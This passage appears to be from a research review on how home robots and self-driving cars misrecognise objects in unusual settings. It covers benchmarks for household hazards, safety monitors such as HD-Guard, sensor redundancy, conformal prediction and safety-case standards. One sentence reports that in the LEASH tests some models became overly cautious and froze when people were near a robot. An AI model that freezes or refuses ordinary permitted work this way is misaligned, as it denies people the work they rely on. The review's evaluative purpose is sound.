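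The best existing model, Seed-2.0-Pro, had an F1 score of 34.7%. A person who did 50 of the tasks scored 98.0%. Seed-2.0-Pro's precision was 41.4% and its recall 29.9%, so it found about 900 hazards, missed about 2,100 and made about 1,270 wrong reports. GLM-5V-Turbo was more lopsided, with about 2,470 misses and 370 wrong reports. Yao and colleagues conclude that models generally overlook hazards more than they invent them. GPT-5.5 is an exception, with about 2,060 misses and 2,140 wrong reports. (Some wrong reports concern real hazards. A model that reports the microwave in the sink as a trip hazard gets both a miss and a wrong report.)

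The share of hazards found varied greatly by kind:

| Hazard | Distinct arrangements in the test | Seed-2.0-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-VL-4B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | 101 | 40% | 57% | 49% |
| Falling object | 56 | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Fire | 34 | 43% | 9% | 51% |
| Danger to children | 13 | 18% | 15% | 24% |
| Electric shock | 5 | 19% | 29% | 28% |
| All | 209 | 30% | 31% | 37% |

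The researchers built the 3,000 hazards by combining 209 arrangements in different ways. The electric-shock figures depend on just five of these arrangements, so they could change a lot with a different five. The low scores for falling objects are more reliable.

A model can miss a hazard because it never looks in the right place. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its F1 score fell only from 30.8% to 28.4% when the researchers stopped it from walking. But it may also fail to recognize hazards it sees. When building the test, Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 ten views of each arrangement with a hint that named the hazard, and kept only the arrangements it accepted. When GPT-5.5 later inspected the rooms without hints, it found fewer than a third of the hazards. Its views were also worse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the views from that of the hint,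 but a robot clearing a table would have neither the better views nor the hint.

Training raised the F1 score of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, from 18.7% to 45.3%, well above that of any larger model in the test. The researchers trained it on 3,158 successful inspections of other simulated homes. For each hazard, they located the first camera frame that contained a clue to it. They then added written reasons for the inspector's actions, describing a general search before that frame and moving closer to check a suspicion after it.

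Training on the actions alone had already raised the score to 37.8%, which accounts for about 70% of the gain. The trained model also walked much more than GPT-5.5, and without walking its score fell to 29.2%, so it seems to have learned how to search as well as what to look for. The test home and its objects were new to the model, but the simulator and the five kinds of hazard were the same, so the gain may be smaller in a real home. Even in the simulator, the model missed 63% of the hazards.

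### Watching for unsafe actions

The similarly named *HomeSafe-Bench*, with a hyphen (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), instead tests whether a VLM watching a video can warn that a household robot is about to cause harm. Its 438 videos come from a physics simulator and a video generator. In each one, people marked when the robot's dangerous course first became visible, the last moment to intervene, the point of no return and the impact.

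A warning between the first two marks earned 100 points. The published scores imply that later warnings earned 50 points before the point of no return and 25 points between then and the impact. Warnings before the danger was visible or after the impact earned nothing. The overall score is the average per video:

| System | Warned too early | Warned in time | No warning before impact | Overall score |
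|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 9% | 28.4 |
| HD-Guard | 25% | 15% | 32% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 29% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 10% | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 11% | 7% | 55% | 16.3 |

(In the remaining videos, the warning came after the last moment to intervene but before the impact.)

InternVL3.5-8B reported a danger at some point in 97% of the videos, but every video contained a danger, so a program that always warned would reach 100%. The many early warnings suggest that some models were partly guessing, or were reacting to a knife or a stove before the robot had done anything wrong. Because the test had no safe videos, it can't measure how often a model would interrupt a robot that was working safely.

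HD-Guard is a monitor that Pu and colleagues built from two VLMs running at different speeds. The fast one, with 9 billion parameters, labels the scene green, yellow or red. Green means the robot can continue, and the monitor checks one frame a second. Red stops the robot at once. Yellow raises the rate to five frames a second and sends the case to a slower model with 30 billion parameters, which reasons about what the objects are, how they are moving and whether they could cause harm. Meanwhile, the fast model keeps checking frames and can still stop the robot.

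This arrangement scored 24.9, compared with 18.0 for the fast model alone, while the average delay rose only from 3.07 to 3.10 seconds. A single larger model, Qwen3-Omni, scored 19.4 with a delay of 6.25 seconds. InternVL3.5-8B scored higher than HD-Guard, but it also gave more than twice as many early warnings.

During a three-second delay, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels about 1.5 metres, and Pu and colleagues note that such hazards typically unfold within one second. They argue that HD-Guard offsets most of the delay by reacting 2.39 seconds early on average. But that average can include warnings that come far too early or too late, and HD-Guard gave no warning before the impact in almost a third of the videos. For the single models, the score uses the moment in the video that the model identifies and doesn't appear to deduct the time the model takes to answer, so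 a warning that counts as timely in the test could reach a real robot after the accident.

HD-Guard's slow model also receives only the last two frames. In one reported failure, the necessary clue was visible only earlier in the video. The same limit would matter if the monitor had watched someone pour bleach into the lemonade bottle, because two later frames would show only a drinks bottle on a table.

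### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

The ASIMOV tests cover a wider range of physical dangers, many of them outside the kitchen. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with scenarios based on US hospital injury reports and robot safety standards. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother.

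When scenarios were described in text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right type of injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. On a separate set of generated videos, accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell less. A text that mentions a child with a pill in his mouth already identifies the child, the pill and where the pill is, but a model given a video has to infer these from the images. The gap therefore suggests that the models had learned a good deal about household dangers but often failed to recognise them by sight. It may not measure that failure exactly, because the text and video scenarios were different and Google's software generated the videos, which could have favoured Gemini.

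Another part of the test gives the model a picture and a limit on what the robot can do, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", then asks it to point to suitable objects. Models pointed to at least one unsuitable object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. After training on 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models did this less often than any other model tested. Jindal and colleagues found no significant loss of pointing accuracy, which matters because a model could also achieve a low rate by pointing to very little.

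These results date from September 2025, and Google has since released newer models and a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) announced on 30 July 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests a model that plans a robot's work and hands the movements to a separate VLA. The planner should refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. The robot needs that last skill when it encounters the lemonade bottle. The announcement gives no scores for the test and refers readers to a separate technical report.

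Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's planner stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. They also report that it finds the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which is enough to overfill a cup.

Google's conditions of use are more cautious than its announcements. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including uses in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. A robot that handles knives in a family kitchen could cause both kinds of harm, but it is unclear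 whether the kitchen counts as such an area.

### Testing what a robot does

A model that gives safe answers may still control a robot unsafely. The driving model Alpamayo 1.5 often wrote that it should stop for a vehicle but barely changed its planned path. Testers therefore need to let the model carry out household tasks and record what happens.

*LEASH* (2026) introduces a closed-loop test of this kind, called RoboRisk, with 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on physical robots. In these tests, some models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot. A robot that freezes whenever someone enters the kitchen may be fairly safe, but it can't clear a table while the family is sitting there.

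*Inspect Robots* (2026) used more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to control a two-armed robot. Six models each received four unsafe instructions 20 times. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped doll in most trials. These refusals are evidence that the models can recognise a harmful request, but not that they would notice a danger while carrying out a harmless one. A request to clear the table gives a model no reason to refuse, and whether an accident happens depends on where the robot puts the towel.

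### What simulated homes leave out

Simulated homes let researchers create fires and falling objects without hurting anyone, but they leave out much of what makes real homes difficult. Yao and colleagues kept only 580 of their 3,042 arrangements because each hazard had to be clearly visible and convincing. In a real home, a towel may be half hidden behind a pan. The simulated inspector also can't smell bleach, feel heat from a hob or lift a cloth to check underneath.

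The simulation covers misnaming poorly too. The researchers gave each kind of object fixed safety properties, for example listing paper as flammable and a knife as unsafe for children. They didn't set out to test containers with unexpected contents, such as the lemonade bottle. Every room also contained at least one hazard, so the test can't measure how many false reports a model would make in a safe room. GPT-5.5 averaged about two wrong reports per inspection. At that rate, a family whose robot inspected one room a day would get about 60 false warnings a month and might well start to ignore them.

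### Injuries in real homes

None of these studies measured injuries or damage caused by robots in people's homes. The hospital reports behind ASIMOV-2.0 and the unsafe-action videos describe ordinary accidents, and Jindal and colleagues say that data on accidents caused by physical AI are scarce. The studies contain no confirmed case of a multimodal home robot hurting someone through misrecognition, but they weren't designed to look for one.

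An absence of known cases would be weak evidence of safety anyway, because home robots of this kind have had little time to build up a record. 1X, for example, planned its first US deliveries of NEO for 2026. If injuries happen independently at a rate of r per robot per year, the chance that N robots work for a year without one is

e^(−rN).

This chance is 5% when rN is about 3. So if 1,000 robots worked for a year without injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as 3 injuries per 1,000 robots a year, at the 95% confidence level.

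Tracing an injury to misrecognition would also require the robot's camera recordings, the labels it assigned, and a record of whether the software or a remote operator was in control. Even with these, investigators could miss the connection, because if someone drinks from the lemonade bottle the next morning, the family may never think to ask who put it in the fridge.

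## Design measures against context errors

To stop a robot from putting bleach in the fridge, its developer can retrain the model, check it against a second model or sensor, monitor its answers for signs of error, or limit what the robot may do. Carmakers have the same options. A check that relies on the same learned expectations as the model can fail at the same time, so each measure's value depends partly on how it differs from that model.

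### Retraining on unusual combinations

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 yes-or-no questions like those in ORIC-Bench. Half were about present objects and half about absent ones. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones. The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for following the required format. The program then compared each score with the others in its group of eight:

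advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

It adjusted the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training went through the 600 questions 15 times.

On ORIC-Bench, which uses different pictures, the model's F1 score rose from 79.55 to 82.79, mostly because it reported fewer objects that weren't there. It reported 10.2% of absent objects as present, down from 15.3%, and missed 24.1% of out-of-place objects, down from 25.5%.

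A model could also raise its score by learning to answer "no" whenever an object suits the scene, because such objects tend to be absent in the training questions, while out-of-place objects tend to be present. Results on other tests are evidence against this. The model's F1 rose from 87.48 to 90.49 on AMBER, which asks about objects, their attributes and their relations, and barely changed on a test of visual illusions. But the main comparison doesn't include a model retrained on 600 ordinary questions, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at this type of question.

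Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained the detector YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. For one version of the detector, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds. For others, they shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved objects within the photograph and used software to fill in the hole left behind. The object keeps its label while its surroundings, size or position change, so those cues become less useful for guessing the label. For comparison, they also retrained the detector without the altered photographs.

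These five versions had 8.9% to 21.1% fewer misses than the comparison detector, but the test used 990 ordinary, unaltered photographs. Misses per picture fell from 0.123 to between 0.097 and 0.112. Each figure equals exactly 1 minus the detector's average precision, so the researchers may have calculated it from that score instead of counting misses. The retrained detectors also made 22% to 36% more reports. If the miss figures are right, additional correct detections can't explain that increase, and many of the new reports were probably duplicates or objects that weren't there.

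Training on swapped backgrounds improved the detector's accuracy on such backgrounds only slightly. On a scale where 1 means as accurate as on unaltered pictures, the score was 0.385 with this training and 0.346 for the comparison detector, a gain that recovers about 6% of the loss. Training on rotated objects helped much more against rotation, raising the score from 0.594 to 0.823.

On the four alterations other than swapped backgrounds, the detector retrained on swapped backgrounds averages 0.879 and the ordinary detector 0.872, a gain of less than 1 point. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points because they compare the retrained detector's average over those four with the ordinary detector's average over all five, including swapped backgrounds, which had by far the lowest scores.

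Part of the difficulty may be that the pictures cover too few combinations of object and place. COCO's 80 kinds of object and the background collection's 365 kinds of place make 29,200 pairs, so 11,000 pictures can't show even half of them. Real streets also vary in weather, light and other objects.

### Adding a second channel

Because retraining leaves so many misses, developers also use *redundancy*, meaning a second channel that can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a car has two channels, each with its own sensor and recognition software, and brakes if either reports an obstacle. Each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss

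1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of the obstacles. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause that defeats both. The joint misses become

0.1 × 1/1,000 + (0.9 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 1/10,000.

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. The pair is still 10 times better than a single channel, but about 100 times worse than first calculated. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so reducing each channel's other misses would hardly help.

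The shared misses may all occur in one kind of scene where the second channel never detects what the first one misses. If animals in city streets make up 1 in 10,000 obstacles and both channels always miss them, those misses alone produce the figure of 1 in 10,000.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, derive nearly the same sum, ρp + p², where p is each channel's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. To measure ρ, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same pictures, ρ was just over 0.7, even if their designs differed. When they learned from separate pictures, ρ fell to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. If ρ were 0.6 for the car's two channels, both would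 miss the same 6 obstacles in 10,000, so the second would catch only 4 in every 10 that the first missed.

These were toy tasks with error rates of 9% to 34%, and rare errors on the road may be either more or less correlated than these. Still, the results suggest that training data matters more than network design. Even the separate training pictures came from one collection, so both networks could learn the same regularities from them. The researchers also trained networks to make different errors, which brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks worse.

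For context errors, the important question is whether both channels have learned the same expectations about scenes:

| Pair | Shared context prior | What the second channel can add |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras with the same model | Almost entirely | A view past mud, glare or an obstruction |
| Two camera models trained on similar pictures | Largely | Protection against one model's individual errors |
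| Camera model and lidar model, both trained on road scenes | Partly | Distance and shape, even in the dark |
| Camera model and a fixed geometric check on lidar data | Hardly at all | Detection of solid obstacles without naming them |

Camera and lidar can still share other causes of failure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) acknowledges that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both, but argues that the two sensors err differently, because the camera may miss an object while the lidar reports a ghost, a false object caused by particles in the air. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an object would stop for the ghost. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove many ghosts, but the car would ignore any obstacle that either sensor missed, which is nearly 2 in 1,000 obstacles in the example above.

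Even separate sensors form a single channel if one network combines all their data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes such sensors as redundant but not independent. It recommends separate channels that can each drive the car, for example one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. Zoox's separate collision checker follows a similar principle.

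Faults between the sensors and the recognition software can also make both channels fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives examples such as frozen or delayed frames and calibration errors that shift one sensor's data relative to another's while each sensor appears to work normally. A lidar return from a sheep could then appear beside the sheep in the camera image, and the software might treat the two as unrelated.

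### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar. The best argument for Tesla's choice is that people drive by sight. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts this, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo contro Tesla* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, argues that cameras can make autonomy both safe and affordable, and that Tesla is proving wrong the experts who insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* reports Elon Musk's claim that lidar and radar can reduce safety when their data conflict with the cameras'.

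Dolgov replies that cameras may be enough to roughly match a human driver, but that with "weak sensing" safety stops improving too early. He describes a Waymo car that drove back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and blocked a camera.

Musk gave some evidence for Waymo's side in October 2026, when he said that the main problem keeping Tesla's robotaxis in Austin from running later was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Waymo's cars run around the clock, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*.

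The kitten is mainly a visibility problem, but weak pixel evidence gives the context prior more influence, so a model whose prior favors an empty road may report one. Lidar can help in this case, and also when the camera model misses a sheep in broad daylight because sheep are unusual on a street.

Human drivers show that images can contain enough information for driving, but this doesn't mean that current models extract it. They also hit animals at night. Musk's point about conflicting sensor data is reasonable. In rain, for example, lidar can detect objects that aren't there. Leaving out lidar avoids such conflicts, but it also removes a measurement that could have corrected the camera's errors.

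For context errors, Waymo has the stronger case, provided that its software can stop the car for an unexplained lidar return even when the camera model hasn't identified the object. Lidar doesn't prevent every such collision; a Waymo taxi ran over and killed a cat named KitKat. Crash records can't settle the dispute yet, because Tesla has driven only 380,000 driverless miles to Waymo's roughly 220 million, according to TechRadar, and the two companies also differ in their maps, software and service areas.

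### Monitoring the answers

A run-time monitor checks the recognition software while the machine is working. One common kind looks for unfamiliar inputs by comparing the network's internal signals for each new picture with those for the training pictures. It raises an alarm if the signals differ too much. This can catch a snowstorm or an unknown animal if the training pictures contained nothing similar.

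A sheep in a city street is harder to catch this way, because the training pictures contained plenty of sheep and plenty of streets. A monitor that compares whole pictures can't flag the scene as unusual, since the sheep may fill only 1% of the image. Comparing only the contents of the sheep's box doesn't help either, because the sheep itself looks normal. Neither approach checks whether sheep and city streets usually occur together. The method that Acharya and colleagues tested does check this, by comparing an object's label with and without its neighbours, but it needs a box around the object, and detectors often don't draw one when the object is out of place.

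A monitor can also compare the answers of several models. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, had three small VLMs describe 300 driving scenes. Software converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, found the pattern that the descriptions had in common, and chose the one that departed from it least. Of the chosen descriptions, 87% contained no inventions, compared with 71% to 80% for the models working alone. Choosing among ten descriptions from a single model gave gains of only 1 to 7 points, so using different models helped. (The researchers shrank the pictures and made the models' wording more random to provoke inventions, so all these rates may be worse than in normal use.)

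Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when all the models' descriptions include the same nonexistent object, which is likely if the scene strongly suggests it. The method may also cause more real objects to be missed. If only one model's description includes the sheep, the software tends to reject that description because it differs from the others, even though it is correct. The study wouldn't detect this error, because a description that omits the sheep contains no invented objects and so counts as a success. The process also takes 0.84 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres. A car should treat a lone report of an obstacle as a reason to slow down rather than as an outlier.

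Research on language models suggests that shared errors are common:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined cases in which two models were both wrong. They gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baselines or more. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, as did models from the same developer.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often discarded its answer.
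- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared, confident errors even between models from different companies, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

These tests used text, so the percentages don't apply to camera images, but the results are still a reason not to assume that VLMs from different companies make independent errors. HD-Guard, the household monitor built from two VLMs, could likewise have the same context biases as the robot it monitors.

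### Keeping several possible labels

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single label with a set of possible labels, and chooses the size of the set so that it contains the right one at a stated rate. The developer starts with labelled pictures that the model didn't train on. For each picture, the developer calculates

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct label.

Suppose there are 999 of these pictures and the developer wants the set to contain the right label 99% of the time. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990 as the limit. If that score is 0.985, the software keeps every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1.5%. The model gives the dark shape a 98% probability of being a shadow and 2% of being a deer, so the software passes both labels to the planner, which can slow down.

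The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. It does require new pictures to come from the same mix as the labelled ones, so it can fail when the car moves to a suburb beside a forest. It also holds only on average. Suppose 1 picture in 1,000 shows an animal in a city street, and the set never contains the right label for those pictures. If it does for 99.1% of the others, the overall rate is

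0.999 × 99.1% ≈ 99.0%,

and the software meets its target while failing on every animal in a street. Developers can calibrate such scenes separately, but a useful limit at 99% takes at least 99 labelled examples of each kind. If the detector never draws a box around the animal, there is no set of labels at all.

In 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. It narrows the robot's options to a set of likely actions and asks a person if more than one remains. For example, it might ask which bowl to put in the microwave when one is plastic and one is metal. But its statistical guarantee on task completion assumes that the robot has described the scene correctly. If the description calls a bottle of bleach "lemonade", putting it in the fridge may be the only action left, in which case the robot would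 do so without asking.

### Falling back to a safer action

An alarm is useful only if the machine has something safer to do. For a car, slowing down is often the least disruptive response. With the reaction time and brakes assumed earlier, a car needs about 18 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 7.5 metres from 30 km/h. A full stop is safer for some hazards, but stopping on a freeway or in front of an ambulance can create a new hazard, so the car may need to find a suitable place to stop first.

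A car can also send a query about a confusing scene to a remote person. Waymo's remote staff answer such queries, while the software keeps control of the driving. This works when the car can wait, as at a blocked road, but not when a dog runs into the road, because a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in the five seconds that a quick answer might take.

A single event can overload remote help by causing many cars to need it at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo taxis requested confirmation at about the same time. Waymo said the backlog delayed its answers and contributed to congestion. A more basic limit is that a car requests help only when its software detects a problem, so a confident error triggers no request.

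Restrictions on when and where a machine works don't depend on an alarm. Tesla's software can enforce the closing time in Austin with only a clock, so the restriction applies even when the model is confidently wrong. However, it prevents only some night driving. The sun sets at about 7 pm in Austin in early October, so a service that closes at 11 pm still operates for nearly four hours after sunset.

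Limiting a home robot's speed and force reduces the harm from misrecognition but does not correct the error. Halving the speed of the 30 kg robot described earlier cuts its kinetic energy from 15 joules to less than 4. A cap on grip strength that is low enough to protect a hamster mistaken for a toy may be too low for opening a jar. Neither limit helps if the robot puts bleach in the fridge or a towel on the hob, because it can do both while moving slowly and gently.

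Those cases call for limits on what the robot may do. A rule against putting anything on the hob works poorly if the robot has to recognise the hob each time, because a model that mistakes the hob for a worktop won't apply the rule. The owner could instead mark the hob's position on the robot's map, so that the rule depends on location. The maker could also let the robot load the washing machine but require a person to check the drum for a cat and press the start button, which takes a few seconds per wash.

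## How the safety of driving systems is tested and argued

After retraining a camera model or adding a lidar check, a developer has to test whether the change worked and then persuade regulators and passengers that the car is safe enough. Context errors make both tasks hard because nobody can list every odd combination of object and place, and each is so rare that ordinary driving gives little evidence about it.

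### A cow in a city street

The standard that deals most directly with such errors is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers hazards that remain when nothing has broken, including those caused by a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly. Engineers call this field SOTIF, after the initials of the title.

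Suppose a cow escapes from a lorry and stands in a city street at dusk. A driverless taxi comes along at 30 mph. Its camera model usually recognises cows in fields but misses this one because of the street, and the taxi hits the cow and injures a passenger. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, go through the standard clause by clause. Applied to the cow, the steps are roughly these:

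1. The developer specifies what the car should do and where. If the specification lists people, cyclists and dogs as things to stop for but leaves out farm animals, it has an *insufficiency of specification*.
2. The developer identifies behaviour that could hurt someone, here driving into a large animal, and sets an *acceptance criterion* for the risk. Say it accepts one such collision per billion miles.
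3. The developer searches for functional insufficiencies and their triggering conditions. The camera model's tendency to miss cows in streets is a *performance insufficiency*. The triggering condition is the cow and the street together, because the model copes with either one alone.
4. The developer changes the design, for example by making the car brake for any large lidar object in its lane. It then repeats the earlier steps, since the change may cause new trouble, such as braking for a cloud of steam.
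5. The developer tests the scenarios it knows about, searches for ones it doesn't, and compares the remaining risk with the acceptance criterion.
6. If the evidence is good enough, the developer releases the car and monitors it on the road, partly to check whether its estimate of the remaining risk was right.

Treating the cow and the street as one triggering condition fits the standard's model of cause and effect. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything else that contributed to the miss, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance.

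The standard also sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a cow behind a fence, which the car passes correctly in tests | Area 2: a cow in a city street, once a tester has found the failure |
| Unknown | Area 4: a goat in a car park, which the car would avoid although nobody has tried it | Area 3: a horse in an underpass, which the car would miss and nobody has tried |

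The cow in the street is in Area 3 (unknown and unsafe) until someone discovers the problem. It then moves to Area 2 (known and unsafe), and a successful fix moves it to Area 1 (known and safe). According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the developer has to establish that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones. The second part is much harder, because a tester who finds ten new failures in a month still doesn't know how many are left in Area 3.

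Choosing an acceptance criterion also leaves a lot of room for judgement. In the standard's worked example, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, an emergency braking system must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. This is cautious in one respect, because most needless braking doesn't lead to a collision. The example relies on a collision statistic, and developers have no such ready-made statistic for cows in city streets.

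### What the other standards cover

Three other documents cover different parts of the problem:

| Document | Main subject | In the cow example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A camera stops sending pictures, so the model never receives an image of the cow |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors in the AI parts of a vehicle | The model's training and test data contain no large animals in streets |
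| UL 4600 | The safety argument for the whole automated vehicle | The developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk to the cow |

ISO 26262 assumes that a car would be safe if everything worked as intended, so ISO wrote a separate standard for cases where the car would be unsafe even then. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use to support a safety claim. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, so a developer would have to design its own test for context errors.

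The treatment of animals differs too. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people, and that ISO 21448 uses the same definition of risk. UL 4600 counts animal injury and death as losses. A developer could therefore leave a cat out of an ISO 21448 analysis if hitting it endangered nobody, but would have to consider it under UL 4600. (A cow weighs several hundred kilograms, so it belongs in both.)

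These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and they are still changing. A second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to ISO's catalogue.

### A safety case for incongruous objects

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 gives whoever writes the case some freedom to decide what "safe" means, so a reader should examine that definition before the evidence.

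For the cow, a developer might claim that its taxi will hit no more than one large animal per billion miles in its operating area, counting only animals it had room to stop for. The argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Large animals stand in the road about once per million miles | Recordings from the fleet | The software that searches the recordings misses the same animals |
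| The car fails to stop for a cow in a street less than once in 1,000 encounters | Simulation, with some runs repeated on a test track | Simulated cows are easier to recognise than real ones |
| The lidar check stops the car even if the camera model reports nothing | Track tests with the camera model's report removed | The main software overrules the check |
| Other animals and other streets give similar results | Tests on a sample of combinations | An untested combination behaves differently |

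The last claim is the weakest. The developer can strengthen the evidence for the others with more data, but no amount of testing with cows establishes what the camera model will do with a horse in an underpass. There is also some evidence against assuming that success carries over, since retraining Zlotnikov and colleagues' detector on swapped backgrounds barely improved its performance on other swapped backgrounds.

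A developer would therefore do better to base the safety argument on the lidar check, which doesn't depend on earlier examples of horses or underpasses. The check works for a horse but not for a flooded road or a coned-off lane, and perhaps not for a duck if it is set to ignore low objects. A safety case that relies on lidar should list the hazards it leaves to the camera model.

### Track, simulation and road

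On a test track, engineers can put a full-size dummy cow in front of the real car, with its real sensors and brakes. They can control the light and repeat the run. But track testing is slow. At five minutes a run, 3,000 runs with one cow in one kind of street would take 250 hours. A track also doesn't look like a city street. Parked cars and painted shop fronts help, but they may not suggest a city strongly enough to cause the error.

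Simulation is much faster. At 20 seconds a run, testing all 29,200 pairs of COCO objects and background places 3,000 times each would take 1,000 computers about 20 days. The main doubt is whether the camera model reacts to a simulated cow as it does to a real one. Engineers can check this by building some of the track scenes in the simulator and comparing the model's misses in the two settings. If the model first detects the real dummy at 40 metres and the simulated one at 70 metres, the simulator makes the task too easy.

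Road testing exposes a car to the real mix of streets, light and traffic, and it can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. But a company can't ethically stage dangerous events on public roads, such as a cow walking into traffic, so it has to wait for them to happen. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was partly funded by the car supplier Continental, assessed ten ways of reducing the amount of road testing, including simulation and choosing routes with more hazards. They found gaps or other serious shortcomings in all ten and concluded that none could completely replace road testing. They acknowledge that their ratings are their own judgement.

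### Making unusual scenes

To choose which object–scene pairs to test, a developer could start with a table of objects and places and use a measure such as normalised pointwise mutual information to find pairs that rarely occur together. The developer would then keep those that could plausibly happen and would be dangerous, such as a cow in a street. A pair such as an elephant in a living room is useful for studying detectors but not for testing a self-driving taxi.

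*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes a related method for driving in general. It combines 21 driving behaviours with operating conditions, such as road layout and weather, to produce families of test scenarios. The same scheme could show which combinations are missing from a company's recordings, though the paper leaves that for future work. To cover context errors, the developer would also have to vary the object and the place independently, since otherwise the recordings could include many cows and many city streets but no cow in a city street.

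Language models can also suggest scenes. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that writes a scene as structured data and runs it in a simulator. If the machine breaks a safety limit during the run, the system flags the scene as an Area 3 discovery and saves the file so engineers can repeat the failure. This works well for producing many scenes with little effort. But a language model probably suggests the kinds of odd scene that people have already written about, and it could miss some of the same combinations as the model under test.

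Another approach starts from failures. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) model the conditions known to trigger perception failures as a network of probabilities, and use a statistical test to help find scenes with new triggering conditions. Experts examine those scenes and suggest what else might have caused the failures. For example, an expert might notice that the animals the system missed were all standing on tram tracks. The researchers then add the suggestions to the network and test it again.

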